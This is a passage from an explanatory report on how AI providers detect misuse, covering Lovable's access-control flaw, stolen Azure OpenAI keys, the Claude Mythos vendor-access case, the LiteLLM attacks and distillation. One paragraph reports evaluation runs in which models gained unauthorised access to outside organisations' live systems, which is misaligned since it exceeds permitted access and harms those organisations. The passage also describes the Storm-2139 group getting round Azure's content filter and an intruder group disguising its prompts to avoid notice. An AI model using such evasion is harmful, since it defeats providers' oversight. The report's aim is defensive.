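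Lovable's timeline suggests a more innocent explanation. New projects had been private by default since November 2025, so the service would have refused access to the newer project anyway. Glitchwire also puts the cutoff between protected and exposed projects at November 2025. To settle the question, the researcher would have needed to request a new project that its owner had deliberately made public, and the quoted posts don't give the newer project's setting. The status of the March report is still disputed, because Lovable says HackerOne closed every report without escalating it.

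### Why the log shows nothing wrong

Here is how a log might record project 1002 when its owner opens it and when a stranger does.

| Caller | Request | Result | Project's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | View project 1002 | 200 (success) | B |
| A | View project 1002 | 200 (success) | B |

A basic log holds only the first three columns, where both requests have a valid account, a documented endpoint and a success code. A working ownership check would have returned a 403 (forbidden) error to A.

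With the fourth column, the provider can search for successful requests in which the caller is not the owner. On Lovable many of these would have been innocent, because the company had encouraged people to browse and copy each other's projects. But from March 2025 the API was supposed to reject strangers' requests for code or chats. Non-owners should therefore have made almost no successful requests for either, except for official templates and projects shared with them, so any rise after 3 February would have been suspicious. Lovable later tried to establish who had viewed what, which suggests that it had at least some of the necessary records.

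### Tests with two accounts

Searching logs can reveal the fault only after somebody has made an improper request, but a test can find it earlier. The provider creates two accounts, uses one to create a project, and uses the other to request that project through every endpoint that accepts a project number. The service should refuse every request. The provider then repeats the requests from the owner's account, and these should succeed. Without this second check, an endpoint that is broken for everybody would pass the test. The BEE-2008 guide advises developers to automate such tests and to block any release in which one user can reach another's data.

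Source code scanners are a poor replacement because, as Auth0 points out, they can't determine who should see which record, and neither can scans for open services. Somebody has to write down the rules. For a service like Lovable, the rules would specify whether access is allowed in each of twelve cases, which combine three kinds of caller (the owner, an invited colleague and a stranger), two visibility settings and two kinds of data (code and chats).

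Automated tests usually create new projects, and after November 2025 new Lovable projects were private by default. A test that relied on the default would have passed throughout the exposure, even though older public projects were still open to other users. The provider therefore needs to keep some old test projects with their original settings. This doubles the combinations to test from 12 to 24, which a computer can still run in a few seconds.

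The provider should run these tests after each release on both the live service and the developers' copy, because the two can have different settings. Lovable had closed this gap in March 2025. If its engineers had written a test for that fix and kept it, it would have failed on 3 February. Lovable says that the February change "should have been caught", but its published list of remedies doesn't include such a test.

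### Alerts on accounts that read widely

The monitoring software also checks for accounts that read many unrelated objects. It counts the owners whose projects each account has opened in the past hour, excluding colleagues' projects and those the owner has shared. Most customers would have a count close to zero, so an account that has opened projects from 300 owners is worth investigating even if every request succeeded. If identifiers are sequential, a caller who requests them in order is even easier to spot.

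This catches bulk copying. It would not have caught @weezerOSINT, who needed as few as five requests, and it would not catch a thief who wants one particular company's code. To catch single requests, the provider has to rely on the ownership rule, which needs no threshold. The monitoring software should look up ownership and sharing independently of the permission code, because the faulty code would report these requests as allowed.

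@weezerOSINT used the password in the Danish non-profit's code to connect directly to its database. As with DeepSeek's database, the API log would not record what somebody reads from a customer's database this way. Separately, Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that 24,664 of 34,545 Lovable-built projects with a Supabase database returned records to visitors who had not logged in.

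### Outside reports as a monitoring system

Lovable's reporting programme failed at triage, the step where staff sort reports by whether they are valid and how urgent they are. Several people independently reported the problem, but the HackerOne staff discarded their reports. The staff were following instructions that still said other users were supposed to see the chats in public projects.

Lovable has since begun to retrain them, and its own security team is reviewing all the earlier reports. It also plans to update the triage instructions whenever a product change affects access to data. This practice would have corrected the instructions in March 2025, when the company closed the chats on purpose, and HackerOne's staff would then have had no grounds to dismiss the report of 22 February. It would not have warned anyone about the February change, because nobody at Lovable knew that the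 change affected access.

Providers can also design triage to catch serious reports even when its instructions are outdated. When a report shows one customer reading another's data, a provider could require one of its own engineers to confirm any decision to close it as intended behaviour. A report that contains working passwords or strangers' personal details could go straight to the security team, whatever the instructions say about the feature. If several people independently report the same "intended" behaviour, either the design or its documentation is wrong, and the company should find out which.

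The usual practice of closing duplicate reports can hide this signal. The researcher said that a follow-up report was marked as a duplicate and closed. Closing duplicates saves time when engineers are already working on the original, but it repeats the mistake if the original was wrongly closed. Under the *HackerOne Process* in the software company GitLab's public handbook, when a new report makes staff realise that they wrongly closed an earlier one, they reopen the earlier report and pay the new reporter as thanks.

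Lovable had also dismissed warnings from other channels. *The hottest new vibe coding startup may be a sitting duck* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Matt Palmer, an employee of Lovable's competitor Replit, contacted Lovable's chief executive in March 2025 about a customer's app that exposed about 500 users' email addresses. Palmer says Lovable told him there was no issue. He and a colleague then scanned 1,645 Lovable-built apps and found 170 that exposed their users' information. In February 2026, according to The Next Web, the entrepreneur Taimur Khan reported 16 vulnerabilities in one app through Lovable's support channel, and the company closed his ticket without a reply. These faults were in customers' apps and separate from the one in Lovable's own API, but the two accounts suggest that Lovable's trouble handling reports went beyond one outdated document at HackerOne.

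### The same fault at Meta AI

Meta's AI assistant had a similar flaw, but the bug report reached people who could fix it. *How could I have accessed other users' Meta AI prompts* (Sandeep, 2025) describes how the function for editing generated images accepted the identifier of anyone's images and returned them with the original prompt. The identifiers were predictable, so an attacker could have collected many users' prompts by trying one number after another (Malwarebytes, *Meta AI chatbot bug could have allowed anyone to see private conversations*, 2025).

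Sandeep Hodkasia, who runs the security testing company AppSecure, reported the flaw on 26 December 2024. Meta deployed a temporary fix on 24 January 2025 and completed the permanent one on 24 April. It paid him a $10,000 bounty and told him it had found no evidence of abuse. He published the details in July.

Meta took 29 days to fix its flaw, which is a long time to leave private prompts readable. Lovable took two hours, but only after 57 days in which its security team didn't know about the flaw. Meta also fixed its flaw before the public learned how it worked, whereas @weezerOSINT described Lovable's while the data was still open. Both companies learned of their flaws from outsiders. Neither Meta's reply nor Hodkasia's timeline gives the date Meta's flaw first appeared, so its detection time is unknown.

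## Stolen customer keys on Azure OpenAI: the Storm-2139 case

Lovable and Meta AI failed to check what each account was allowed to see. Even a service that always checks this will give a thief with a stolen API key the same access as the key's owner.

In 2024 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 used stolen keys to generate images through Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's cloud service for OpenAI's models, and resold the access to others. Nearly everything public about the group comes from Microsoft's court filings and blog posts, so the details are mostly Microsoft's allegations.

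### How the group obtained and resold access

According to Microsoft's *Proposed Amended Complaint* (2025), an Azure API key is a string of 52 random letters and numbers. Nobody could realistically guess one, so the group had to find copies. Developers sometimes leave keys in code they publish, and thieves run programs that search public code for them. Masada wrote for Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit in January 2025 that the group had collected exposed credentials from public websites (*Taking legal action to protect the public from abusive AI-generated content*).

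Microsoft is more cautious in the complaint, filed seven weeks later. It says it doesn't know exactly how the defendants got all the keys, and that at least one defendant had a history on a site that trades in breached data. A provider that searches public code for its customers' keys won't find those held only in a thief's private collection.

The group resold access through a reverse proxy, a server that receives requests and forwards them to another service. A buyer typed a prompt into a simple image-making program, which sent it to the proxy. The proxy attached a stolen key, passed the request to Azure and returned the image. Buyers didn't have to write code, and Azure received a correctly formatted request with a real customer's key.

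Azure rewrites prompts by default to make images safer. The program also tried to stop this rewriting, and it told buyers when the content filter had rejected a prompt. Microsoft alleges that this feedback helped the group learn how to get around the filter. The system could also remove the metadata that identified an image as generated by Azure.

Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and supplied them at various prices; and users. An anonymous email to Microsoft's lawyers, reproduced in the post, claimed that one proxy had over 3,500 users, but nobody has confirmed that number. The complaint alleges that one defendant built a version of the proxy for Google's cloud and had what looked like stolen Google keys.

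### What Microsoft noticed in July 2024

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that somebody was using customers' keys to generate prohibited content. It learned that the keys were stolen only after it investigated. The victims of the theft included several US companies. The keys were used to generate thousands of images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

It is unclear how long Microsoft took to detect the misuse. The complaint dates the first specific misuse to 26 July, which would mean that Microsoft noticed within days. But it also says the defendants devised the scheme at some point before July, and 26 July may be only where Microsoft's evidence starts. Microsoft keeps prompts for up to 30 days, so even if investigators had preserved everything immediately, they could have read prompts only as far back as late June.

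The misuse continued until at least 17 September, 53 days after the first date in the complaint. Microsoft says it would have gone on longer if the company had not cancelled and replaced the customers' keys. Undated slides hosted by the US National Conference of State Legislatures (NCSL), apparently from Microsoft, give the number of replaced keys as 379.

Those 53 days could mean that Microsoft was slow to cancel keys it knew about, or that it cancelled each one quickly and the group had plenty more. Microsoft has not published when it identified or cancelled each key, so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is correct.

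### The lawsuit and its outcome

Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia on 19 December 2024, the date given in Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024). Its claims ranged from computer fraud to racketeering. The lawsuit was also a way to get evidence, because Microsoft could tell from its logs which key a request used but not who had typed the prompt.

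The court allowed Microsoft to seize a website the group relied on. A company spokesperson said in CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* that Microsoft could now redirect the site's traffic to its own investigators. The court also let Microsoft demand evidence early and have it preserved on other companies' systems.

The filings became public on 10 January 2025, and members of the group began to blame each other. Some published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, and several suspected members emailed the lawyers tips about their associates.

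On 27 February Microsoft named four defendants: Arian Yadegarnia of Iran, Alan Krysiak of the United Kingdom, Ricky Yuen of Hong Kong and Phát Phùng Tấn of Vietnam. It had also identified a person in Illinois but dropped its claims against that person to avoid complicating a possible criminal case. Microsoft said it was preparing criminal referrals in the United States and abroad.

By July 2026 there was no sign of a conviction. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, a list of the Digital Crimes Unit's main cases, claims that the seizure cut off the group's revenue, but mentions no arrest or judgment. It mentions arrests and prison sentences in other cases, so it would probably have mentioned any in this one. The amended complaint alleges that the defendants continued the scheme until at least January 2025, months after Microsoft replaced the keys, which suggests they had other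 sources of access.

### What Azure's abuse monitoring examines

Azure's monitoring starts with its content filter. Microsoft's complaint lists the filter's four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and four levels of severity, from safe to high. Depending on the customer's settings, the filter can block a prompt before the model answers it or remove part of the answer.

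A separate system then checks how often harmful content appears in a customer's requests and how severe it is. A novelist might send one violent prompt, but several hundred in a day suggest abuse. When the system finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample of the customer's prompts and the model's answers for review.

AI models now do this review by default, and employees step in where necessary. Microsoft added the AI review to its documentation in November 2024, four months after it discovered the stolen keys. The AI review doesn't store the text it examines. For human review, Azure keeps prompts and answers in a separate store for each region, divided by customer. Employees need a manager's approval to see them, and can view only content that the system has flagged or that is part of a suspicious pattern.

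When Microsoft emails a customer about confirmed abuse, the customer usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem. Microsoft can suspend customers who don't respond, or whose abuse is severe or recurring.

Some customers can opt out of part of this monitoring. To apply for modified abuse monitoring, customers must have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme, and Microsoft may set stricter conditions for advanced models. Automated checks may still examine approved customers' requests as they arrive, but without stored prompts or human review. If the checks suggest severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can restrict the customer's access or ask the customer to turn human review back on. Customers need separate approval to switch off the content filter.

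### Which of these checks could reveal a stolen key

The content filter and the pattern detector can show that an account is breaking the rules, but not whether the customer, an employee or a thief is responsible. The complaint suggests that Microsoft's investigation started with such a detection. A human reviewer has a better chance of working out who is responsible. If someone suddenly uses an accounting firm's key to generate sexual images of actors, the reviewer may wonder whether the firm sent the requests.

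The email to the customer is meant to warn abusers, but it may also be the best test for theft in the documented process, because an innocent customer can reply that it never sent the prompts. This works only if somebody reads the message and Microsoft considers the possibility of theft before it suspends the customer. Otherwise the victim loses service as well as money.

This kind of detection depends on the thief generating prohibited content. The amended complaint describes three users, in Argentina, Paraguay and Denmark, who gained access unlawfully but did not appear to generate content that broke Microsoft's rules. If they had been the only ones using stolen keys, the filter would have flagged nothing. Someone who steals a key to write ordinary software without paying for the model is just as hard to catch by reading prompts.

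A key stolen from an exempted customer is also harder to investigate, and it is worth more to a thief if the customer is approved to run without the content filter. There is no public evidence that Storm-2139 looked for such keys, but these risks give providers a reason to watch them more closely.

Microsoft lets customers attach user information to their calls, which can provide another clue. If a company always attaches an identifier from its own system, a request with no identifier, or with one the company never issued, may come from outside its app.

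Azure's published description doesn't mention comparing a key's current use with its past use. Microsoft may do this, since the slides on the NCSL site list new internal fraud detections and new alerts in Defender, its security product, among the changes made after the case. The slides don't explain how the detections or alerts work.

### How to compare a key with its own past

A provider can build such a check from its request and billing records, even for customers whose prompts it doesn't store.

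The monitoring software first builds a baseline, a record of how the customer normally uses the key. For each hour of the week, it calculates the average number of requests over the past few months and the standard deviation, which measures how much that number usually varies. It treats each hour separately because 300 requests may be normal on Monday morning and very odd on Sunday night. It also lists the models the key has used in the past four weeks and the regions its requests came from.

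The software then gives each new hour a deviation score. Real systems use more complicated formulas, but a simple one is

$$S = \max\left(0, \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right) + 3m + 3r$$

where $x$ is the number of requests this hour, $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation for that hour, $m$ is the share of requests to models that are new for this key, and $r$ is the share from new regions. The provider chooses the weight of 3 and the score that triggers an alert. Suppose it sets the alert at 6.

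The numbers in this example are invented. An insurance company uses a key for a text model, always from the same region. It sends 400 requests in a typical office hour (standard deviation 60) and 4 in a typical hour at night (standard deviation 2). The table shows the score for three ways a thief might use the key.

| Thief's requests (invented) | Company's own requests | Total | Score | Alert at 6? |
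|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 for images, 3 a.m., new region | 4 | 304 | 155.9 | Yes |
| 60 for text, 11 a.m., usual region | 400 | 460 | 1.0 | No |
| 60 for images, 11 a.m., new region | 400 | 460 | 1.8 | No |

The careless thief's activity at 3 a.m. is obvious, but the patient thief adds 60 requests to a busy hour and gets a score of only 1, well within the company's normal variation. Using an unfamiliar model and region raises the score only to 1.8, because the company's own traffic dilutes the thief's.

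Lowering the alert threshold to 1 would catch the patient thief, but if the company's traffic follows a bell curve, about one in six office hours of normal use would also trigger it. One customer would then produce six or seven false alarms a week. The provider could instead raise an alert whenever a key first uses a new model from a new region, however few the requests. This would catch the thief in the last row, but it would also flag every customer who tries out an image model while moving to a new data centre.

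Adding up requests over a longer period helps more. Over a 40-hour office week the patient thief makes 2,400 requests, which raises the company's total from 16,000 to 18,400. If the hours varied independently, the weekly total would have a standard deviation of about 380, and the excess would be more than 6 standard deviations. In practice they don't, because a storm can bring in insurance claims all week. A 15 per cent rise may also just mean that the company has more customers. And if nobody investigates, after a few months the baseline includes the thief's requests, so they count as normal.

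With 300 keys like this one, a thief could run a profitable proxy that forwards 720,000 requests a week without triggering an alert. But only the provider can see that one server is using the keys of 300 unrelated companies. The provider can count how many customers' keys each network address uses and investigate when an address with no history suddenly uses dozens. This check will also flag some innocent businesses, such as a software firm that runs apps for many clients. The thief can respond by renting more addresses, but this costs money and makes the service harder to run.

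Baselines are of little use against networks of fraudulent accounts opened by the abuser, which have no honest past.

### From an alert to a cancelled key

After an alert, the provider has to decide what to do before it knows whether the key was stolen. If it cancels the key immediately, it may shut down a hospital's chatbot over an alert triggered by a new feature. If it waits and the key was stolen, the thief keeps spending the customer's money.

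The provider can reduce both harms by restricting the key to its usual models, regions and volume while it contacts the customer. In the invented example, this would block almost all of the thief's 3 a.m. requests without affecting the insurance company's own. If the customer confirms the theft, the provider issues a new key, the customer installs it, and the provider cancels the old one. Investigators should then look for other keys used from the same addresses, because a proxy can switch to its next key within seconds.

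### Finding leaked keys first

Secret scanning may let a provider cancel a key before a thief uses it. The provider gives code-hosting services such as GitHub the format of its keys. These services search newly published code for matching strings and send any they find to the provider. The provider checks whether they are live keys, and can then cancel them automatically and tell their owners.

Automatically cancelling a key is easier to justify after finding it in public code than after a deviation score. A live key in public code is already compromised, even if nobody has used it yet, so precision is close to 100 per cent. The search works best if every key contains a fixed, recognisable prefix, because code contains many random strings that aren't keys.

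Thieves scan the same code, so the provider has to be quick. Scanning also misses keys in private code, in chat messages and on hacked computers. Since Microsoft couldn't explain how the group got all its keys, it's impossible to say how many of the 379 a scan would have caught.

Spending caps limit the damage when other defences fail. A customer who expects to spend $1,000 a month can tell the provider to refuse requests after $1,200. This stops a thief who would otherwise run up a $50,000 bill, but the patient thief in the example adds only 15 per cent and stays below the cap. With a hard cap, a less patient thief can also use up the budget and take the customer's own product offline, so many customers prefer a warning to a cut-off.

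A more thorough solution is to get rid of permanent keys. Azure customers can use Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service, which gives a program a temporary token once the program proves its identity. A copied token soon stops working, so old ones have no resale value. Microsoft already advises customers to use Entra ID for live products, yet keys remain the default on most Azure services, probably because they are easy to set up. Short-lived tokens don't help against an intruder who controls the customer's server and can request new ones, or who has somebody's login, as with the contractor credentials in the Claude Mythos Preview case.

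### How the trade has changed since

Reselling of AI access continued after the Virginia lawsuit. Sysdig, a cloud security company, named the theft of model access "LLMjacking" in 2024. In early 2026 it described an intruder who found a company's Amazon cloud credentials in public storage, took control of the account within minutes and used AI models on Amazon Bedrock. An intruder with that much control can create a new AI key instead of stealing one. A new key has no past usage to compare against, so the provider also needs a baseline of normal activity for the whole account.

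Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, described another group in *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (2026). It says the group searched the internet for poorly protected AI servers, tested which ones worked and sold access to them through an online marketplace. Like some of the open servers that Intruder found, these servers may use the owner's key to pass requests on to commercial models. If so, counting keys per address won't detect the abuse.

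Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked keys, reported in 2026 that some Google API keys published on websites could be used to access Google's Gemini models, so nobody had to steal them. For years Google had told developers that they could put certain keys, such as those for showing a map, in a website's public code. These keys identified the project for billing and gave little other access. If somebody later turned on Gemini for the same project, its old keys could give access to Gemini too.

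A secret scanner that treated those keys as harmless would not have flagged them. A baseline of each key's normal use would have worked much better, since a key that has only ever loaded maps should not suddenly start sending prompts to a language model. But Google could have avoided the problem without monitoring by giving existing keys access to a new service only when their owners asked for it.

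## Access through suppliers: Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026

In April 2026, a small group reportedly used the login of a contractor who tests models for a provider to reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public. Such contractors already have valid logins, whereas Storm-2139 had to find keys that belonged to other people.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, so the company offered it only to selected organisations, to help them fix their own systems before attackers had anything similar. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026) reported that this programme, Project Glasswing, began with 12 named partners, including Anthropic, and around 40 other organisations. On 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model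 Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using the model since launch day.

### What Anthropic confirmed and what Bloomberg's source claimed

An Anthropic spokesperson said the company was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos through the environment of one of its outside vendors. According to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*, the company had detected no breach beyond that environment and no compromise of its own systems. Anthropic did not name the vendor or confirm that the access took place.

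The rest comes from one unnamed person and documentation that Bloomberg viewed. The Next Web says the group also provided screenshots and a live demonstration. A demonstration is good evidence that the group could use the model, but it can't show how or when they gained access.

Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* reproduces the source's account of how the group got access. The group belonged to a channel on Discord, a chat service, whose members look for information about unreleased models. One member had permission to use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company for which they had done contract work. The group then guessed Mythos's online location based on the format Anthropic had used for other models. The source said that a breach at Mercor, an AI training start-up, had revealed such details.

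The source also said that the group avoided cybersecurity prompts and tried tasks such as building simple websites so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The group claimed access to other unreleased Anthropic models, but nobody has confirmed this. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) attributes to Bloomberg the claim that outsiders exploited accounts and API keys that testing vendors shared. That claim deserves less weight because neither Slashdot's extracts nor The Next Web's summary includes it.

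Anthropic's statement refers to a report, which suggests that Anthropic learned of the access from Bloomberg. If so, Anthropic took about 14 days to find out. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* on 23 April that the group still had access, but the article cites Bloomberg's report from two days earlier, so it doesn't show that Anthropic was slow to respond.

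Fourteen days is well within the 30 days that Anthropic may keep prompts, so investigators could probably have seen everything the group did unless the vendor had a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic doesn't seem to have published what they found. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from 22 May, describes the work of about 50 partners but doesn't mention the incident.

### Why a guessable address should not matter

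Callers usually choose a model by putting its name in the request. Shane Fry of RunSafe Security told eSecurity Planet that the group reportedly got in "by just changing a model name" (*Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*). Model names follow a pattern because customers have to work with them, and they don't stay secret for long because every partner's engineers type them into code. A provider should therefore assume that everybody knows them. Fortune had already reported that Mythos existed, after a security lapse left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

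If authorization works, knowing the model's name doesn't give a caller access, because the service refuses anyone without permission to use Mythos. Ideally, it gives the same refusal for a restricted model as for a nonexistent one, so that outsiders can't confirm a guessed name.

Two different failures could explain how the contractor's request succeeded. The first row of the table shows, for comparison, what should have happened.

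| Contractor's company | Anthropic's check | Result | What Anthropic could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not approved for Mythos | Works | Refusal | A refused request for a restricted model |
| Not approved for Mythos | Missing, or treats all test models as one group | Success | A company outside the approved list using Mythos |
| Approved, though the contractor isn't | Covers companies but not people | Success | An approved company using an approved model |

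The Next Web argues that the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls and the vendor's, which fits the last row. If the second row applies, the fault is mostly Anthropic's, because Anthropic decides which accounts its models answer. The public evidence doesn't show which row applies. The group's claim about other unreleased models, if true, is weak evidence that one permission covered all test models, but a company that evaluates unreleased models might also have had proper approval for each of them.

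### What traffic from a vendor looks like

If the company was approved, Anthropic had little evidence of misuse. The requests would have arrived with a valid credential from the vendor's usual network address, and the prompts were harmless. A few hobbyists also add very little to the traffic of a company whose business is testing models. On launch day, no account had any past use of the model for comparison, and every partner's traffic spiked.

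It was slightly odd that people with early access to a model known for cybersecurity were using it to build simple websites. But evaluators also try ordinary tasks, and nothing in these prompts would have led a content filter to send them to a human reviewer.

Anthropic may see only the vendor's account, but the vendor's own records could show who logged in, on which computer, and whether that person had an evaluation to do that day.

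### Controls on vendors' access

The most direct remedy is to grant access per person and per model. The provider issues each contractor a separate credential, lists the models that the current assignment requires, and sets an expiry date. Nobody can use a new model until someone adds it to their list. Keeping the lists accurate takes work because contractors come and go.

Approving people individually doesn't stop them from sharing their logins with friends. David Lindner, head of information security at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people across the partner companies probably had access to Mythos, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. He may be right, but with individual credentials the provider can at least tell whose login leaked and cancel it without cutting off the whole vendor.

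Two later events suggest how much depends on this level of detail, since Anthropic could quickly remove one company but not a particular group of individuals. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, summarising a Wired report, says the White House told Anthropic to end the South Korean company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic did so right away. Then, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Outlook Business' *Anthropic's Mythos Still Accessible to Early Users Despite US Shutdown Order*, Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply and couldn't immediately separate the affected users from the rest, so it shut the models down for everyone. The comparison is rough, because a provider may know who a user is without knowing their nationality.

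The provider can also require vendors to send it login records for any environment that reaches its models, then use software to match each request to a login. If a request reaches Mythos at 2 a.m. when no approved evaluator was logged in, the provider should ask the vendor why. Vendors have other clients to protect, so the contract should limit the records to those involving this provider's models. An intruder who controls the vendor's systems can falsify the records or stop sending them, so the provider should treat missing records as an alert, as it would for one of its own servers.

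Alerts on the first use of a restricted model take little work to review when few organisations have access. Mythos has about 50 partners, and an account outside the approved list should never get an answer from it, so even one successful request justifies an investigation. First use by a new person is more common. If, for illustration, 2,000 employees of partner companies try the model in its first month, the provider gets about 65 such alerts a day. Software can close those that match the list of approved people and leave the rest for staff.

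Guessing may also leave traces in Anthropic's logs, which should contain requests for models that don't exist unless the group was right the first time. Customers often mistype names, but several plausible names for unreleased models from one account are unlikely to be typing errors. Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, which sells digital decoys, recommended in Hackread's article that companies plant traps for intruders who have already got in. A provider could register a few decoy model names in its usual format. Customers would have no reason to request one, so each request would be worth investigating.

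These alerts are useful only if somebody searches the records. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and found six in which its models had gained unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports that all six took place in the environment of Irregular, an outside company that runs evaluations. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* that a search of about 481 million transcripts found four evaluations, all built by the same partner, in which models reached the open internet.

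Here the intruders were models rather than people, but the activity again took place on a vendor's systems. This time Anthropic had transcripts showing what had happened. It began its review only after OpenAI disclosed a similar incident.

### Model gateways and the Mercor breach

The naming details that reportedly helped the group came from Mercor, which recruits people to give AI companies feedback on their models. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that intruders got into Mercor through the open-source software LiteLLM and allegedly took about 4 terabytes of data, including job candidates' personal information. Meta paused its contracts with Mercor. Bloomberg withheld the name of the company through which the contractor had access to Anthropic's models, so there are no grounds for assuming it was Mercor.

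LiteLLM is a model gateway, a program that a customer places between its own applications and the APIs of several AI providers. (The API gateway described earlier belongs to the provider.) Suppose a company has 40 applications that use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Without a model gateway, each application needs a key for every provider it uses, and its developers must learn each provider's request format. With a model gateway, every application sends its requests in a single format, and the gateway translates them, attaches the right provider's key and returns the answers. The gateway can also give each application its own internal key, set budgets and log all requests in one place.

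This is safer in one respect, because the 40 applications no longer contain providers' keys that might leak. But an intruder who gets into the gateway can take all the keys at once. A gateway also makes monitoring harder for the provider, because many people and programs share one key and one address.

### Malicious LiteLLM releases, March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public library that programmers install Python software from. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the added code searched the computer for passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets, including those in environment variables, where programs often keep API keys. The code sent them to a web address that resembled one of LiteLLM's own.

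In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran automatically when it built new versions. They believe that attackers had already tampered with Trivy, and that LiteLLM picked up the bad copy because it hadn't pinned the scanner to one known version. The scanner ran in the same environment as the rest of the build, where every step had access to permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The attackers took these credentials and published their own versions directly, without changing LiteLLM's public source code, so reviewing that code would not have revealed the attack.

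An outside company, FutureSearch, noticed the attack by accident. According to Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon*, a mistake in the malicious code made it start copies of itself until FutureSearch's machine crashed. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public report of the problem with automated comments and used a maintainer's account to close it as "not planned".

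The published times conflict. LiteLLM says the versions were available from 10:39 UTC for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. Integrity360 puts FutureSearch's discovery at 11:48, and *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) says FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI. If both are right, people could install the malicious code for at least 69 minutes. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed or upgraded the software between 10:39 and 16:00 that day to check their systems, which is the safer period to use.

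Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged gateway were not affected, because that package uses fixed versions of its components. Dholakia and Jaff say they have since replaced the exposed credentials, and they plan to separate the stages of the build, switch to temporary publishing credentials and wait before adopting new versions of third-party software. They also had an outside firm review the last 20 releases, which showed no sign of tampering.

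An AI provider can't see the theft, which happens on its customers' computers, but public notices like LiteLLM's give a date and a list of affected versions. The provider can warn customers whose requests show they use LiteLLM, and watch for an unusual number of keys being used from new IP addresses after 24 March. If this happens to hundreds of unrelated customers' keys in the same week, the cause is probably a common supplier.

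### A flaw in LiteLLM's key check

LiteLLM's next problem was an ordinary programming error. When the gateway checked a caller's key against its database, it copied the key into the text of the database command. This is the same kind of injection flaw that CodeWall's agent found in Lilli. NIST's *CVE-2026-42208 Detail* explains that someone without a valid key could read the gateway's database, possibly change it, and gain access to the credentials it managed. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 for severity.

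The flaw was present from version 1.81.16 until version 1.83.7 fixed it. It affected 1.82.6, the version LiteLLM had told users to return to after the March attack, and 1.83.0, the new release it had described as clean. Neither version contained the March attackers' code, but both could be attacked without logging in. Dholakia and Jaff had written in late March that, based on their investigation so far, nobody could attack the gateway that way. Within about a month, LiteLLM's maintainers published a warning about such an attack.

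Attackers exploited the flaw within 36 hours of its disclosure (The Hacker News, *LiteLLM CVE-2026-42208 SQL Injection Exploited within 36 Hours of Disclosure*, 2026). On 8 May the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, with a repair deadline of 11 May. A customer who waited until the deadline to patch would have been more than a week behind the first attackers. Patching doesn't secure keys already copied, so customers who were late also had to replace every provider key in the gateway.

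### OpenAI and Mixpanel, November 2025

Some suppliers hold data about a provider's customers without having access to its models. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how developers used the website where they manage their API accounts. In November 2025, OpenAI warned those developers that an incident at Mixpanel might have exposed private information about them. The breach exposed account data but didn't reach the API itself.

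*Issue 285* of an API security newsletter, whose writer received the warning, reports that OpenAI advised developers to watch for convincing phishing emails. A thief with a list of people who manage API accounts could send them a message that appears to come from OpenAI and asks them to log in and confirm their key. If someone did, the thief would have a working key without having broken into OpenAI or the developer's company.

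OpenAI couldn't have detected a breach of Mixpanel's systems from its own API logs. In such cases, a provider depends on the supplier to detect the intrusion and report it promptly. The provider can limit the damage beforehand by sending the supplier less data. For example, an analytics company can count page visits using a random number for each visitor, without names or email addresses. After a breach, the provider can watch the affected accounts more closely for logins from new places and newly created keys.

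## Mass querying of Claude to train rival models, 2026

A company can copy a rival's model without breaking into its systems, by opening accounts, sending the model millions of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic forbids this form of distillation and doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but it says that several Chinese AI companies harvested Claude's answers on a huge scale in 2026. Some of the traffic used stolen keys, as in the Storm-2139 case, but much of it came from accounts opened with false details. Those accounts had no legitimate owner who might report unexpected charges, and outside researchers couldn't see the traffic, so Anthropic had to detect it itself.

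### The three companies Anthropic named in February

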